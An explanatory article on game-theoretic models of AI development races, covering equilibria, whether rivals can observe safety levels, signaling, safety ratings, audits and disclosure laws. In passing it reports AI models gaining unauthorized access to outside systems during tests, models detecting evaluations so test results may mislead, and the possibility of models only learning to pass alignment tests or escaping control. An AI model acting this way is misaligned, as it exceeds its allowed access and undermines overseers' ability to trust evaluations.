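# AI race models in which developers observe each other's safety levels

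## The race model and what observing safety adds to it

An AI race model describes mathematically how several developers, which may be companies or states, compete to build a powerful AI system first when each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Such models belong to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers use them to work out how much competition reduces safety and how likely a disaster then becomes. When these models vary what the developers know, they mostly vary knowledge of who is ahead, and much less often knowledge of how careful each developer is being. A company that learns its rival is testing thoroughly, or holding back a finished system, might become more careful in turn, but it might also relax or hurry.

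AI race models generally use two quantities, a developer's capability and its safety level. Capability is how far the developer's technology has advanced, or how able the developer is to build that technology. The safety level, s, is how much precaution the developer takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), though some models allow only Safe and Unsafe.

All the models assume a trade-off between safety and speed, but the reasons for it differ. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a firm cannot spend the same money on reaching artificial general intelligence sooner and on making it safe. Above a critical market size, firms in this model race even though success has negative expected value. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes many rounds of development. A careful developer pays a cost that a careless one avoids, and moves at speed 1 while the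 careless one moves faster.

The risk in that second model is private, meaning that a setback harms only the developer that cut corners. Other models include a shared risk of a disaster that harms every developer. One developer's caution protects another only when the risk is shared.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, each a best response to the others, so no player can gain by being the only one to change.

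An equilibrium can still be bad for everybody in it. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in Turocy and von Stengel's *Game Theory* (2003), two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and one who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0), so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 2. If cooperating means choosing Safe and defecting means choosing Unsafe, this is the bleakest race model.

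### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that was published in *AI and Society* in 2016, introduced the baseline model of an AI race. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of 0. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a loser's precautions do not make the outcome safer.

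A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival succeeds instead. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which extends the model to firms that pledge part of their winnings to good causes, interprets e = 0.4 as meaning that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Because success is uncertain, a team's expected payoff is its own s if it wins and (1 − e) times the winner's s if it loses.

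Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and their enmity is 0.5. The more capable team is the leader and the other is the laggard. The capability gap, written Δ, is 0.2. If both take full precautions, the leader wins and nothing goes wrong. But the laggard can overtake by setting its safety level a little more than 0.2 below the leader's. It then wins with an AI that is less likely to work. Whether overtaking is worthwhile for the laggard depends on how careful the leader is.

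| Leader's safety level | Laggard's payoff if it stays behind | Laggard's payoff if it just overtakes (slightly under) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If the leader's safety level is s, the laggard's payoff is s − Δ from just overtaking and (1 − e)s from losing. Overtaking is better for the laggard when s is above Δ/e, so Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is more than 1) is the highest safety level the leader can keep without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. In this example that level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the leader wins the race with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

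The laggard ends up at a safety level of 0.2, where the two scores are equal and the leader wins under the model's rule that the more capable team always wins. The expected payoffs are 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the laggard. If both had stayed at full safety, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. A capability gap of 0.5 would have let the leader be fully safe. With the gap at 0.2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

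The race has other equilibria besides 0.4 and 0.2. A leader at 0.3 and a laggard at 0.1 are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by moving alone, and so are other pairs down to 0.2 and 0. The formula Δ/e gives the safest equilibrium, which is also where a gradual descent from full safety would stop.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through a descent of this kind, each cutting its precautions little by little as the others cut theirs. Teams could hardly do this without seeing one another's safety levels, and they could not do it at all if they chose only once. The informal account therefore relies on a series of observed moves that the formal game does not include. Armstrong and colleagues vary only what teams know about capability, and find that more of this information can increase the danger. They mention uncertainty about safety levels only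 in a footnote, among possible refinements.

### Why observation needs a later choice

If all developers choose their safety levels once and at the same time, observing those levels cannot affect anyone's choice, because the choices have already been made. Each developer's strategy is a single safety level and cannot be conditional, such as "0.8 if my rival is careful, 0.2 if not".

Suppose the leader in the example raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.5, hoping the laggard will follow. The laggard chooses without seeing this, so it stays at 0.2. The leader's score drops to 0.3 against the laggard's 0.4, the laggard wins with an AI that has an 80% chance of disaster, and the leader's payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.1. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the general point that the race in the Armstrong model is static, so questions of observability do not arise.

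Players move "at the same time" if none of them knows the others' choices when making their own, even if they choose on different dates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Its example is two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may commit months before the other, but the game is simultaneous if neither learns of the other's plan before fixing its own. By the same reasoning, a developer that settles its testing programme in March and a rival that settles one in September are moving simultaneously if the first programme stays secret, but not if the rival sees it before choosing.

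The simplest change is to have the developers move in sequence. The first mover sets its safety level, and the follower sees it before choosing its own. (Economists writing about two-firm markets often call the first mover the "leader", but in a race the leader is the developer ahead in capability, which need not move first.) Such games are solved by backward induction, which means working out what the follower would do after each possible first move, then finding the first mover's best choice given those replies.

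Turocy and von Stengel show how much this can matter in a game where an internet provider chooses high or low quality and a customer chooses whether to buy. The provider's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High quality | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the customer cannot see the quality before deciding, low quality gives the provider a higher payoff whether or not the customer buys. The customer expects low quality and stays away, and both get 1. If the provider instead commits first and the customer sees its choice, the customer buys when quality is high (getting 2 rather than 1) and refuses when it is low (getting 1 rather than 0). The provider then gets 2 from high quality and 1 from low quality, so it chooses high quality.

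If the customer in that table got 3 rather than 1 by refusing a high-quality offer, the game would be the Prisoner's Dilemma and the benefit of visibility would disappear. The follower would defect whatever it saw, the first mover would expect this, and both would defect, just as they do when neither sees the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to correct the common idea that the prisoners' problem is a lack of communication. Visibility helps a careful first mover only when seeing its caution makes the follower want to change its choice in the first mover's favor.

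Observing safety levels can also do harm. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Backward Induction* includes Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who needs a mismatch always loses if they have to show their coin first. A developer would be in a similar position if a rival could work out exactly how far to cut corners by observing how cautious that developer is.

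Observation also matters when the same players meet repeatedly, because each can base its next choice on what it saw in the last round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who defects against a cooperator gains one point at once (3 rather than 2), but loses one point in every later round (1 rather than 2) if the other player responds by defecting from then on. Turocy and von Stengel note that cooperation can then be rational, provided fear of future punishment outweighs the gain from defecting today. This punishment requires somebody to notice the defection. The race in *To regulate or not* has many rounds, with a choice between SAFE and UNSAFE. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory version in which people's unsafe choices depended on their opponents' earlier choices and their own position in the race. After controlling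 for those two factors, their measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict later choices.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without rounds. Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from a full pause to full speed, and each observes the other's progress. A firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival does not slow too, which makes restraint less risky than in a game with one irrevocable choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, the only decision is when to stop for good. After one firm stops, only the other still has a choice, and it can respond once it learns of the stop.

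A developer that sees a rival's safety level before choosing its own can respond in three ways. It can reciprocate, being safe only if the rival is. It can free-ride, spending less on safety because the rival's caution has already lowered the shared risk. Or it can exploit, cutting safety to overtake a rival slowed by its own caution. The customer who buys after seeing high quality is roughly a reciprocator. The laggard in the Armstrong model would exploit the leader if it saw the leader's safety level of 0.6 and could still choose its own.

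Few published models vary how well developers can observe each other's safety levels. Armstrong and colleagues vary what teams know about capability, and the later *Information Hazards in AI Races* belongs to the same line of work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, like Armstrong's team, have firms decide once, with no chance to revise. The two models by Fudenberg and Koh let firms observe each other and vary how quickly the information arrives, but firms observe rivals' capabilities or whether they have stopped, rather than their safety levels. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, no firm chooses a safety level in the sense used here. Safety research advances by itself at a fixed rate, and being careful means not getting too far ahead of it.

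Much of the theory on visible caution therefore has to come from models of repeated play, stopping and public commitment, by treating a safe move, a pause or a promise as a safety level that the rival can see. This substitution can mislead, because a pause holds back capability and so probably shows eventually in what a developer releases, whereas a developer that cuts its testing may release just as much as before, and sooner.

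## Whether a developer's safety level can be treated as something rivals see

A model in which the follower sees the first mover's safety level assumes that safety is a single quantity, that a rival can measure it accurately and in time, and that the developer cannot choose what the rival sees. None of these assumptions fits AI companies in 2026 well. How much this matters depends on whether the rival is deciding to reciprocate, free-ride or exploit.

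### What the safety level stands for

In the Armstrong model, s is both the speed a team gives up and the probability that its AI works. A real developer knows roughly how much speed it is giving up, but not the resulting probability that its AI works. People also use "safety" for several things between these two, and rivals can see some of them much better than others.

| Possible meaning of s | What a rival can see | When |
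| --- | --- | --- |
| Money and staff spent on safety | Whatever the company announces | After the spending, if ever |
| Written policy | The published text | On publication |
| Conduct (tests run, releases delayed) | Published test results, release dates, announced pauses | Mostly at release or later |
| Safeguards in force | How released models respond to harmful requests, but little about controls on internal use | From release |
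| True probability of disaster | Nothing directly | Perhaps only after a disaster |

Safety spending is mostly hidden. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly report card on AI companies, does not grade investment in protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), because companies rarely disclose it. Written policies are the easiest to see, but they are weak evidence of what a company will do. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds, and some cited their competitors' behavior.

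Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public papers and risk reports, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. These public documents are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be.

Anyone with access to a released model can test some of its safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, rates how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could score well on that rating and still have weak controls on the models it uses internally. Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier that screens for dangerous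 content.

Nobody can observe the true probability of disaster. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on the alignment tests. Newer OpenAI models also detect evaluations more often, according to FORSMILE's Japanese news digest *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), so their test results may not show how they behave outside tests.

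A low probability of disaster does not imply a high safety level either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If so, the risk could rise as the models become more capable, even if Anthropic takes the same precautions.

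### Four ways observation falls short

A single s has to combine several kinds of precaution, usually as an average. Suppose an AI works safely only if its testing and security both hold up, and that the two fail independently. A developer at 0.6 on both succeeds with probability 0.36. A developer at 0.9 on testing and 0.3 on security has the same average but succeeds with probability 0.27. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes the general problem that when there are more possible states than signals, one signal has to stand for several states. A modeler can avoid this by giving each kind of precaution its own level, but the game then becomes much harder to solve.

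Noise is simpler to add, since the rival sees s plus a random error. In the earlier example, with its capability gap of 0.2, the laggard overtakes a leader at 0.6 by cutting its own level to slightly under 0.4. Suppose the laggard misreads the leader's level but treats its reading as exact. If it reads 0.7, it cuts only to just under 0.5 and loses the race. If it reads 0.5, it cuts to just under 0.3 and wins, but the chance of disaster is 70% rather than 60%.

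In models with only Safe and Unsafe, noise means that the rival sometimes mistakes one for the other, and the effect of a report depends on what the rival believed beforehand. Take a report that is right 80% of the time. If half of all developers are careful, a report of Safe makes it 80% likely that this one is. If only a fifth are careful, the same report brings the probability to just 50%. (Noise can also reduce the value of moving first.)

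When observation is delayed, a rival responds to a developer's past safety level rather than its current one. This detection lag can be long, partly because developers are slow to notice their own failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. One dated from January, but a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed it. Anthropic found it only after coming across further transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, so no rival could have responded to it in the spring. Models of repeated races have to allow for detection lags because a long one can change which equilibria are possible.

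Selective disclosure needs a different kind of model, in which the developer has several pieces of evidence and chooses which to show. Suppose a careless developer runs five independent safety tests and has a 50% chance of passing each. It will pass at least one about 97% of the time, so a rival learns almost nothing from one published pass. Rosenstock notes that companies can mislead this way without saying anything false, by stressing a good result on one measure and omitting poor results on related ones.

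If publishing safety evidence had no disadvantages and nobody could forge it, a rival could treat silence as bad news, and careful developers would publish to avoid suspicion. In an AI race, though, a developer may stay silent because the evidence might help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, gives an example from outside safety. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. A rival cannot easily tell whether such a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a weakness.

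Public wording can also leave out information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but gave readers little idea how close the figure was to 2.

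For the October review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival with only the public version would therefore probably have overestimated Anthropic's safety level. Unlike random noise, errors from this kind of selection may well favor the company every time, so more reports of the same kind will not average them out.

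### Signaling a hidden safety level

If rivals cannot see s, they have to infer it from what they can see. Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signals" for anything observable that suggests a developer's technology and methods are good for society. These signals include ethical principles and agreements to outside audits, but also ordinary conduct that the developer never intended as a message.

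Rosenstock starts from a simple game in which a sender sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages. A receiver who cannot see the coin has to work out from the message how it landed. If both gain whenever the receiver is right, they will soon settle on a shared code. Developers in a race lack this common interest, since a careless developer may also want its rivals to think it is careful. A rival therefore learns very little from a published list of ethical principles, because a careless developer can publish the same list.

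A signal can show a rival that a developer is careful if careless developers find it too costly to copy. Let V be what a developer gains when its rival believes it is careful. The signal separates the two types if it costs a careful developer less than V and a careless one more than V. Suppose V is 3, and an outside audit costs a careful developer 1 and a careless one 5, because the careless one would first have to repair its testing. Only the careful developer agrees to the audit. If a lenient auditor reduces the careless developer's cost to 2, both agree, and the rival can no longer use the audit to distinguish them.

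A signal can also be partly informative. Suppose half of developers are careful and all of them send the signal, while 40% of careless developers fake it. The probability that a developer sending the signal is careful is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%.

Rosenstock argues that making a signal costly has the same effect on incentives as making it hard to fake. In her 2018 model with O'Connor, players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can apologize after defecting. Cooperation can evolve if apologies are either costly or hard to fake. The players must also meet often enough, and some must be willing from the start to risk exploitation by accepting apologies.

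Signaling safety is a particular problem in a race, because whatever makes a signal credible may also slow the sender down. In the Armstrong example, if the leader used up half of the capability gap to convince its rival that it was careful, the highest safety level it could safely keep would fall from 0.4 to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

A public argument in October 2026 shows how hard it is to apply the cost test to real companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz accepts that the safety measures were expensive,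 but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. If circumstances would have forced a careless company to delay the same model, the delay is not evidence of caution, however much it cost.

### Ratings, auditors and disclosure laws

Outsiders can do some of the observing. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says its index is meant to make safety practices visible and comparable, and so to put reputational pressure on companies. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathers public documents, benchmark results, news reports and survey answers. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the domains they know, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), and Mistral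 came last with an F (0.33).

The companies' ranking depends on this averaging. Meta finished above the Chinese company Z.ai overall and beat it on risk assessment, D+ to F. Z.ai was ahead on current harms, C- to D-, a domain that includes how released models score on safety benchmarks. A rival mainly worried about a shared disaster would probably not want to average those two domains.

The grades also depend on what companies disclose. The four companies that did not answer the survey (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the four lowest overall scores. Perhaps careless companies are less willing to answer, or perhaps not answering lowered their grades. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot verify what companies tell it. This edition uses evidence only up to June 3, so a rival that consulted the grades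 in early December was relying on evidence at least six months old.

If the grades do affect reputations, they may become less informative. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target) and suggests using a variety of methods rather than a single score.

Evaluators inside the companies can see more than outsiders can. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator with access to several rivals could in principle tell each whether the others were being careful, without passing on their secrets. Amodei has called embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down.

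Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes that remark and disagrees. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to employees of the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. The terms of access also vary. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. In the later study of research speed, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Such a disclosure would help a rival, which could at least learn that something important was missing.

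US state laws will make more safety information public. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarizes the main requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require much the same of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but with incident reports due within 72 hours. These laws mostly reveal written policy. The incident reports go to state authorities, so a short reporting deadline does not guarantee a short detection lag for rivals.

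Audits could reveal more about developers' conduct. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Audits may start sooner at the federal level. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How much rivals learn will depend on how much of the audits becomes public.

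### When a rough signal is enough

A modeler could reply that the rival only needs to see something that tends to be higher when s is higher, rather than s itself. For example, a developer might be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to be careful. With the report that is right 80% of the time, a single "Safe" is enough to meet that threshold if half of developers are careful, but not if only a fifth are. Once the probability is above 60%, a more exact reading would not change the decision.

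Pauses and delayed releases are easier to see than a safety level, so they might serve as a rough signal of it. But outsiders can recognize a delay only if they knew the planned date, and the reason for it may have nothing to do with the developer's own caution. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, after a preview limited to "trusted partners." *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for that limit so that it could assess the model's capabilities. A rival that took the delay as a sign of OpenAI's safety level would have wrongly attributed the government's caution to the company.

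A pause in training is harder to see than a late release. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI stated that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, according to FORSMILE. Cotra had written on September 25 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. In both cases the evidence was the companies' own statements, and a careless company could easily make the same claims if nobody checked them.

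A pause confirmed by an embedded evaluator is probably a good enough signal for models of reciprocity. A company deciding whether to match a rival's pause mainly needs to know that the pause is real, and the evaluator could confirm this without measuring the rival's safety level, s.

Exploiting the leader's safety level takes more precision, at least in the Armstrong model, where misreading that level by just 0.1 made the laggard lose the race or take more risk than it needed to. A real laggard might do better to watch what the leader releases and when.

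The assumption is weakest for free-riding. Nobody can measure how much a rival's caution has lowered the shared risk, or whether the risk has fallen at all. But a developer only has to believe the risk has fallen to free-ride. A good grade or a favorable risk report could persuade it to relax when the rival's safety level is actually low, which would leave the shared risk higher than if it had seen neither.

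## Three responses to a rival's visible caution

A developer that cuts its precautions after seeing a careful rival may be free-riding or exploiting, and observers cannot tell which from its conduct alone. A small two-player game can distinguish these two responses from each other and from reciprocity. The game's numbers are chosen to produce each response once and are not estimates for any real race.

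Two developers compete for a prize B worth 100, and each chooses Safe or Unsafe. If they choose alike, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is Unsafe, it wins with probability q. The probability of disaster is 0 if both are Safe, d₁ if one is Unsafe and d₂ if both are, and a disaster wipes out the prize for both. Being Safe costs c = 5, whoever wins. These are a developer's expected payoffs:

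| Developer's choice | If the rival is Safe | If the rival is Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | B/2 − c | (1 − q)(1 − d₁)B − c |
| Unsafe | q(1 − d₁)B | (1 − d₂)B/2 |

The first mover chooses, and the follower sees that choice and takes the higher payoff in the matching column. The three responses then have exact definitions:

- The follower reciprocates if it is Safe after seeing Safe and Unsafe after seeing Unsafe.
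- It free-rides if it is Unsafe after Safe but Safe after Unsafe, and would be Safe both times if safety cost nothing (c = 0).
- It exploits if it is Unsafe after Safe, but would be Safe there if cutting corners gave it no advantage in the race (q = 0.5).

Three sets of values produce them.

| Case | q | d₁ | d₂ | Follower's payoffs after Safe | Follower's payoffs after Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
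| Reciprocity | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Safe 45, Unsafe 42 | Safe 13, Unsafe 25 |
| Free-riding | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | Safe 45, Unsafe 49 | Safe 44, Unsafe 35 |
| Exploitation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 | Safe 45, Unsafe 72 | Safe 3, Unsafe 32 |

### Reciprocity: the stag hunt

In the reciprocity case, a developer that is Unsafe while its rival is Safe wins 70% of the time but creates a 40% chance of disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.6 × 100 = 42, a little less than the 45 it would get by being Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, a Safe developer would probably lose and still face most of the danger, so it would get 13, compared with 25 from being Unsafe too.

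Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. If neither developer sees the other's choice, there are two equilibria, both Safe and both Unsafe. Compared with choosing Unsafe, a developer that chooses Safe gains 3 if its rival is also Safe and loses 12 if its rival is Unsafe, so it should choose Safe only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. The payoff when both are Safe is nearly twice the payoff when both are Unsafe, but moderately distrustful developers would still choose Unsafe.

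When the follower can observe the first mover's safety level, the first mover knows the follower will match it. The first mover therefore chooses Safe, which gives it a payoff of 45 instead of 25.

This depends on the first mover's choice being final. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see each other but can always change speed. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria in their model, so firms may get stuck in the worse equilibrium even though they can see each other, because neither has fixed its choice first.

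### Free-riding: chicken

In the free-riding case, being Unsafe gives no advantage in the race. One Unsafe developer adds only a 2% chance of disaster, but two bring it to 30%. If a follower sees a Safe rival, it can be Unsafe and get 49 rather than 45, because skipping safety saves it 5 and the added risk loses it only 1. If it sees an Unsafe rival, being Unsafe too would raise the risk from 2% to 30%, so it chooses Safe and gets 44 rather than 35.

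This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The first mover can use the order of play to its advantage. If it chooses Safe, the follower chooses Unsafe and the first mover gets 44. If it chooses Unsafe, the follower has to choose Safe and the first mover gets 49. It therefore chooses Unsafe and leaves the other developer to take precautions.

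Whether this makes the race more dangerous depends on the comparison. Mutual safety would have no risk of disaster, and the observed game has a risk of 2%. But mutual safety is not an equilibrium in this case even if the choices are secret. If both developers randomize, each is Safe about 69% of the time in equilibrium. Both are then Unsafe about 9% of the time, and the overall risk of disaster is about 3.7%. Compared with that, observation makes the race safer and the burden less equal. (The two developers together also get 93, more than the 90 from mutual safety, though people outside the game who would suffer in a disaster might not share their view.)

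### Exploitation: the prisoner's dilemma

The exploitation case is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An Unsafe developer facing a Safe rival wins 90% of the time and gets a payoff of 72, while the rival gets 3. Being Unsafe is also better against an Unsafe rival (32 rather than 3), so both developers are Unsafe and get 32 each, though they would get 45 each if both were Safe.

As in the earlier version of that game, observation makes no difference in a single play, but it can when play is repeated. An outsider would see only two careless developers. To know that exploitation was the reason for their carelessness, the outsider would have to work out what the follower would have done if the first mover had been careful.

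### Separating the motives

If the rival is Safe, a follower that switches from Safe to Unsafe saves c and gains (q − 0.5)(1 − d₁)B from its better chance of winning, but loses d₁B/2 because a disaster may destroy the prize.

| Case | Advantage in the race | Cost saved | Loss from added risk | Net gain from being Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocity | 12 | 5 | 20 | −3 |
| Free-riding | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
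| Exploitation | 32 | 5 | 10 | 27 |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the incentive to speed up AI development into discounting of the future, the shared hazard and a contest for the prize.

Setting c to 0 ends the free-riding, because the follower then gets 50 from being Safe and 49 from being Unsafe. The exploiter stays Unsafe, since it gets 72 that way and 50 from being Safe. Setting q to 0.5 ends the exploitation, because against a Safe rival the exploiter now gets 45 from being Safe and 40 from being Unsafe. Even against an Unsafe rival, it would get 35 from being Safe and 32 from being Unsafe. This change doesn't affect the free-riding, because q was already 0.5 in that case. So a subsidy that covered the cost of testing could stop a free-rider but probably not an exploiter, which would give up its precautions even if they were free.

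Real developers could well have both motives. Suppose q = 0.55, d₁ = 0.12 and d₂ = 0.5. After its rival chooses Safe, the follower gets 48.4 from Unsafe and 45 from Safe. It would choose Safe if we removed either the cost of safety (50 against 48.4) or the advantage in the race (45 against 44), so both definitions apply. If neither change alone were enough to make it choose Safe, either motive would be sufficient by itself to make it choose Unsafe.

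### Strategic complements and substitutes

Economists call two players' choices strategic complements if more of one makes more of the other worthwhile, and strategic substitutes if it makes less worthwhile. Which of these applies in this game depends only on the disaster probabilities. By choosing Unsafe, the follower gains the same advantage in the race and saves the same cost whether its rival is Safe or Unsafe. But it adds d₁ to the probability of disaster if its rival is Safe, and d₂ − d₁ if its rival is Unsafe.

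Safety levels are complements if d₁ is larger than d₂ − d₁. In the reciprocity case, the first careless developer adds 40 percentage points of risk and the second adds only 10, so caution reduces risk most when the rival is also cautious. Safety levels are substitutes if d₂ − d₁ is larger, as in the free-riding case, where the first careless developer adds 2 points and the second adds 28. Which case is more realistic depends on how the developers' separate risks combine.

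Even when safety levels are complements, a developer may not match its rival's caution. In the exploitation case, the added risks are 20 and 16 points, so safety levels are weakly complementary. But a rival's caution reduces the gain from being Unsafe only from 29 to 27, which is far too little to change the follower's choice.

A game of chicken also need not involve free-riding. If q rises to 0.6 in the example with two motives, the follower still chooses Unsafe after seeing Safe and Safe after seeing Unsafe. But it would now choose Unsafe against a Safe rival even if safety were free (52.8 for Unsafe against 50 for Safe), so it is exploiting the rival's caution. The laggard in the Armstrong model resembles this follower because it overtakes only if the leader is careful enough.

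### The dispute over which game the AI race is

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that sorts AI safety scenarios by the type of game they represent, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Much of the public argument is about whether the race to build the most powerful systems is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A developer that visibly holds back can expect its rival to do the same in a stag hunt, but to take advantage in a prisoner's dilemma.

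In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a race between two countries can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, which the paper calls a coordination game. Each country chooses baseline or accelerated development. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to reach AGI first, but if either accelerates, both suffer the same loss. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone is larger than that loss, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The expected gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the loss is 10 and a stag hunt if it is 25.

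*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is a stag hunt. In its model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If both pause, nothing changes. If either builds, there is some probability of doom, in which the winner loses control of its AI. Pausing is the best response to a rival's pause if that probability is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad doom is. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

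*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be very unstable in a tight race, and to a 2026 post by Hunter Ash. The essay quotes Ash's argument that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if doom is much more likely than not. The essay replies that the required probability of doom is that high only if doom is no worse than winning is good, and that this threshold does not depend on how bad losing is.

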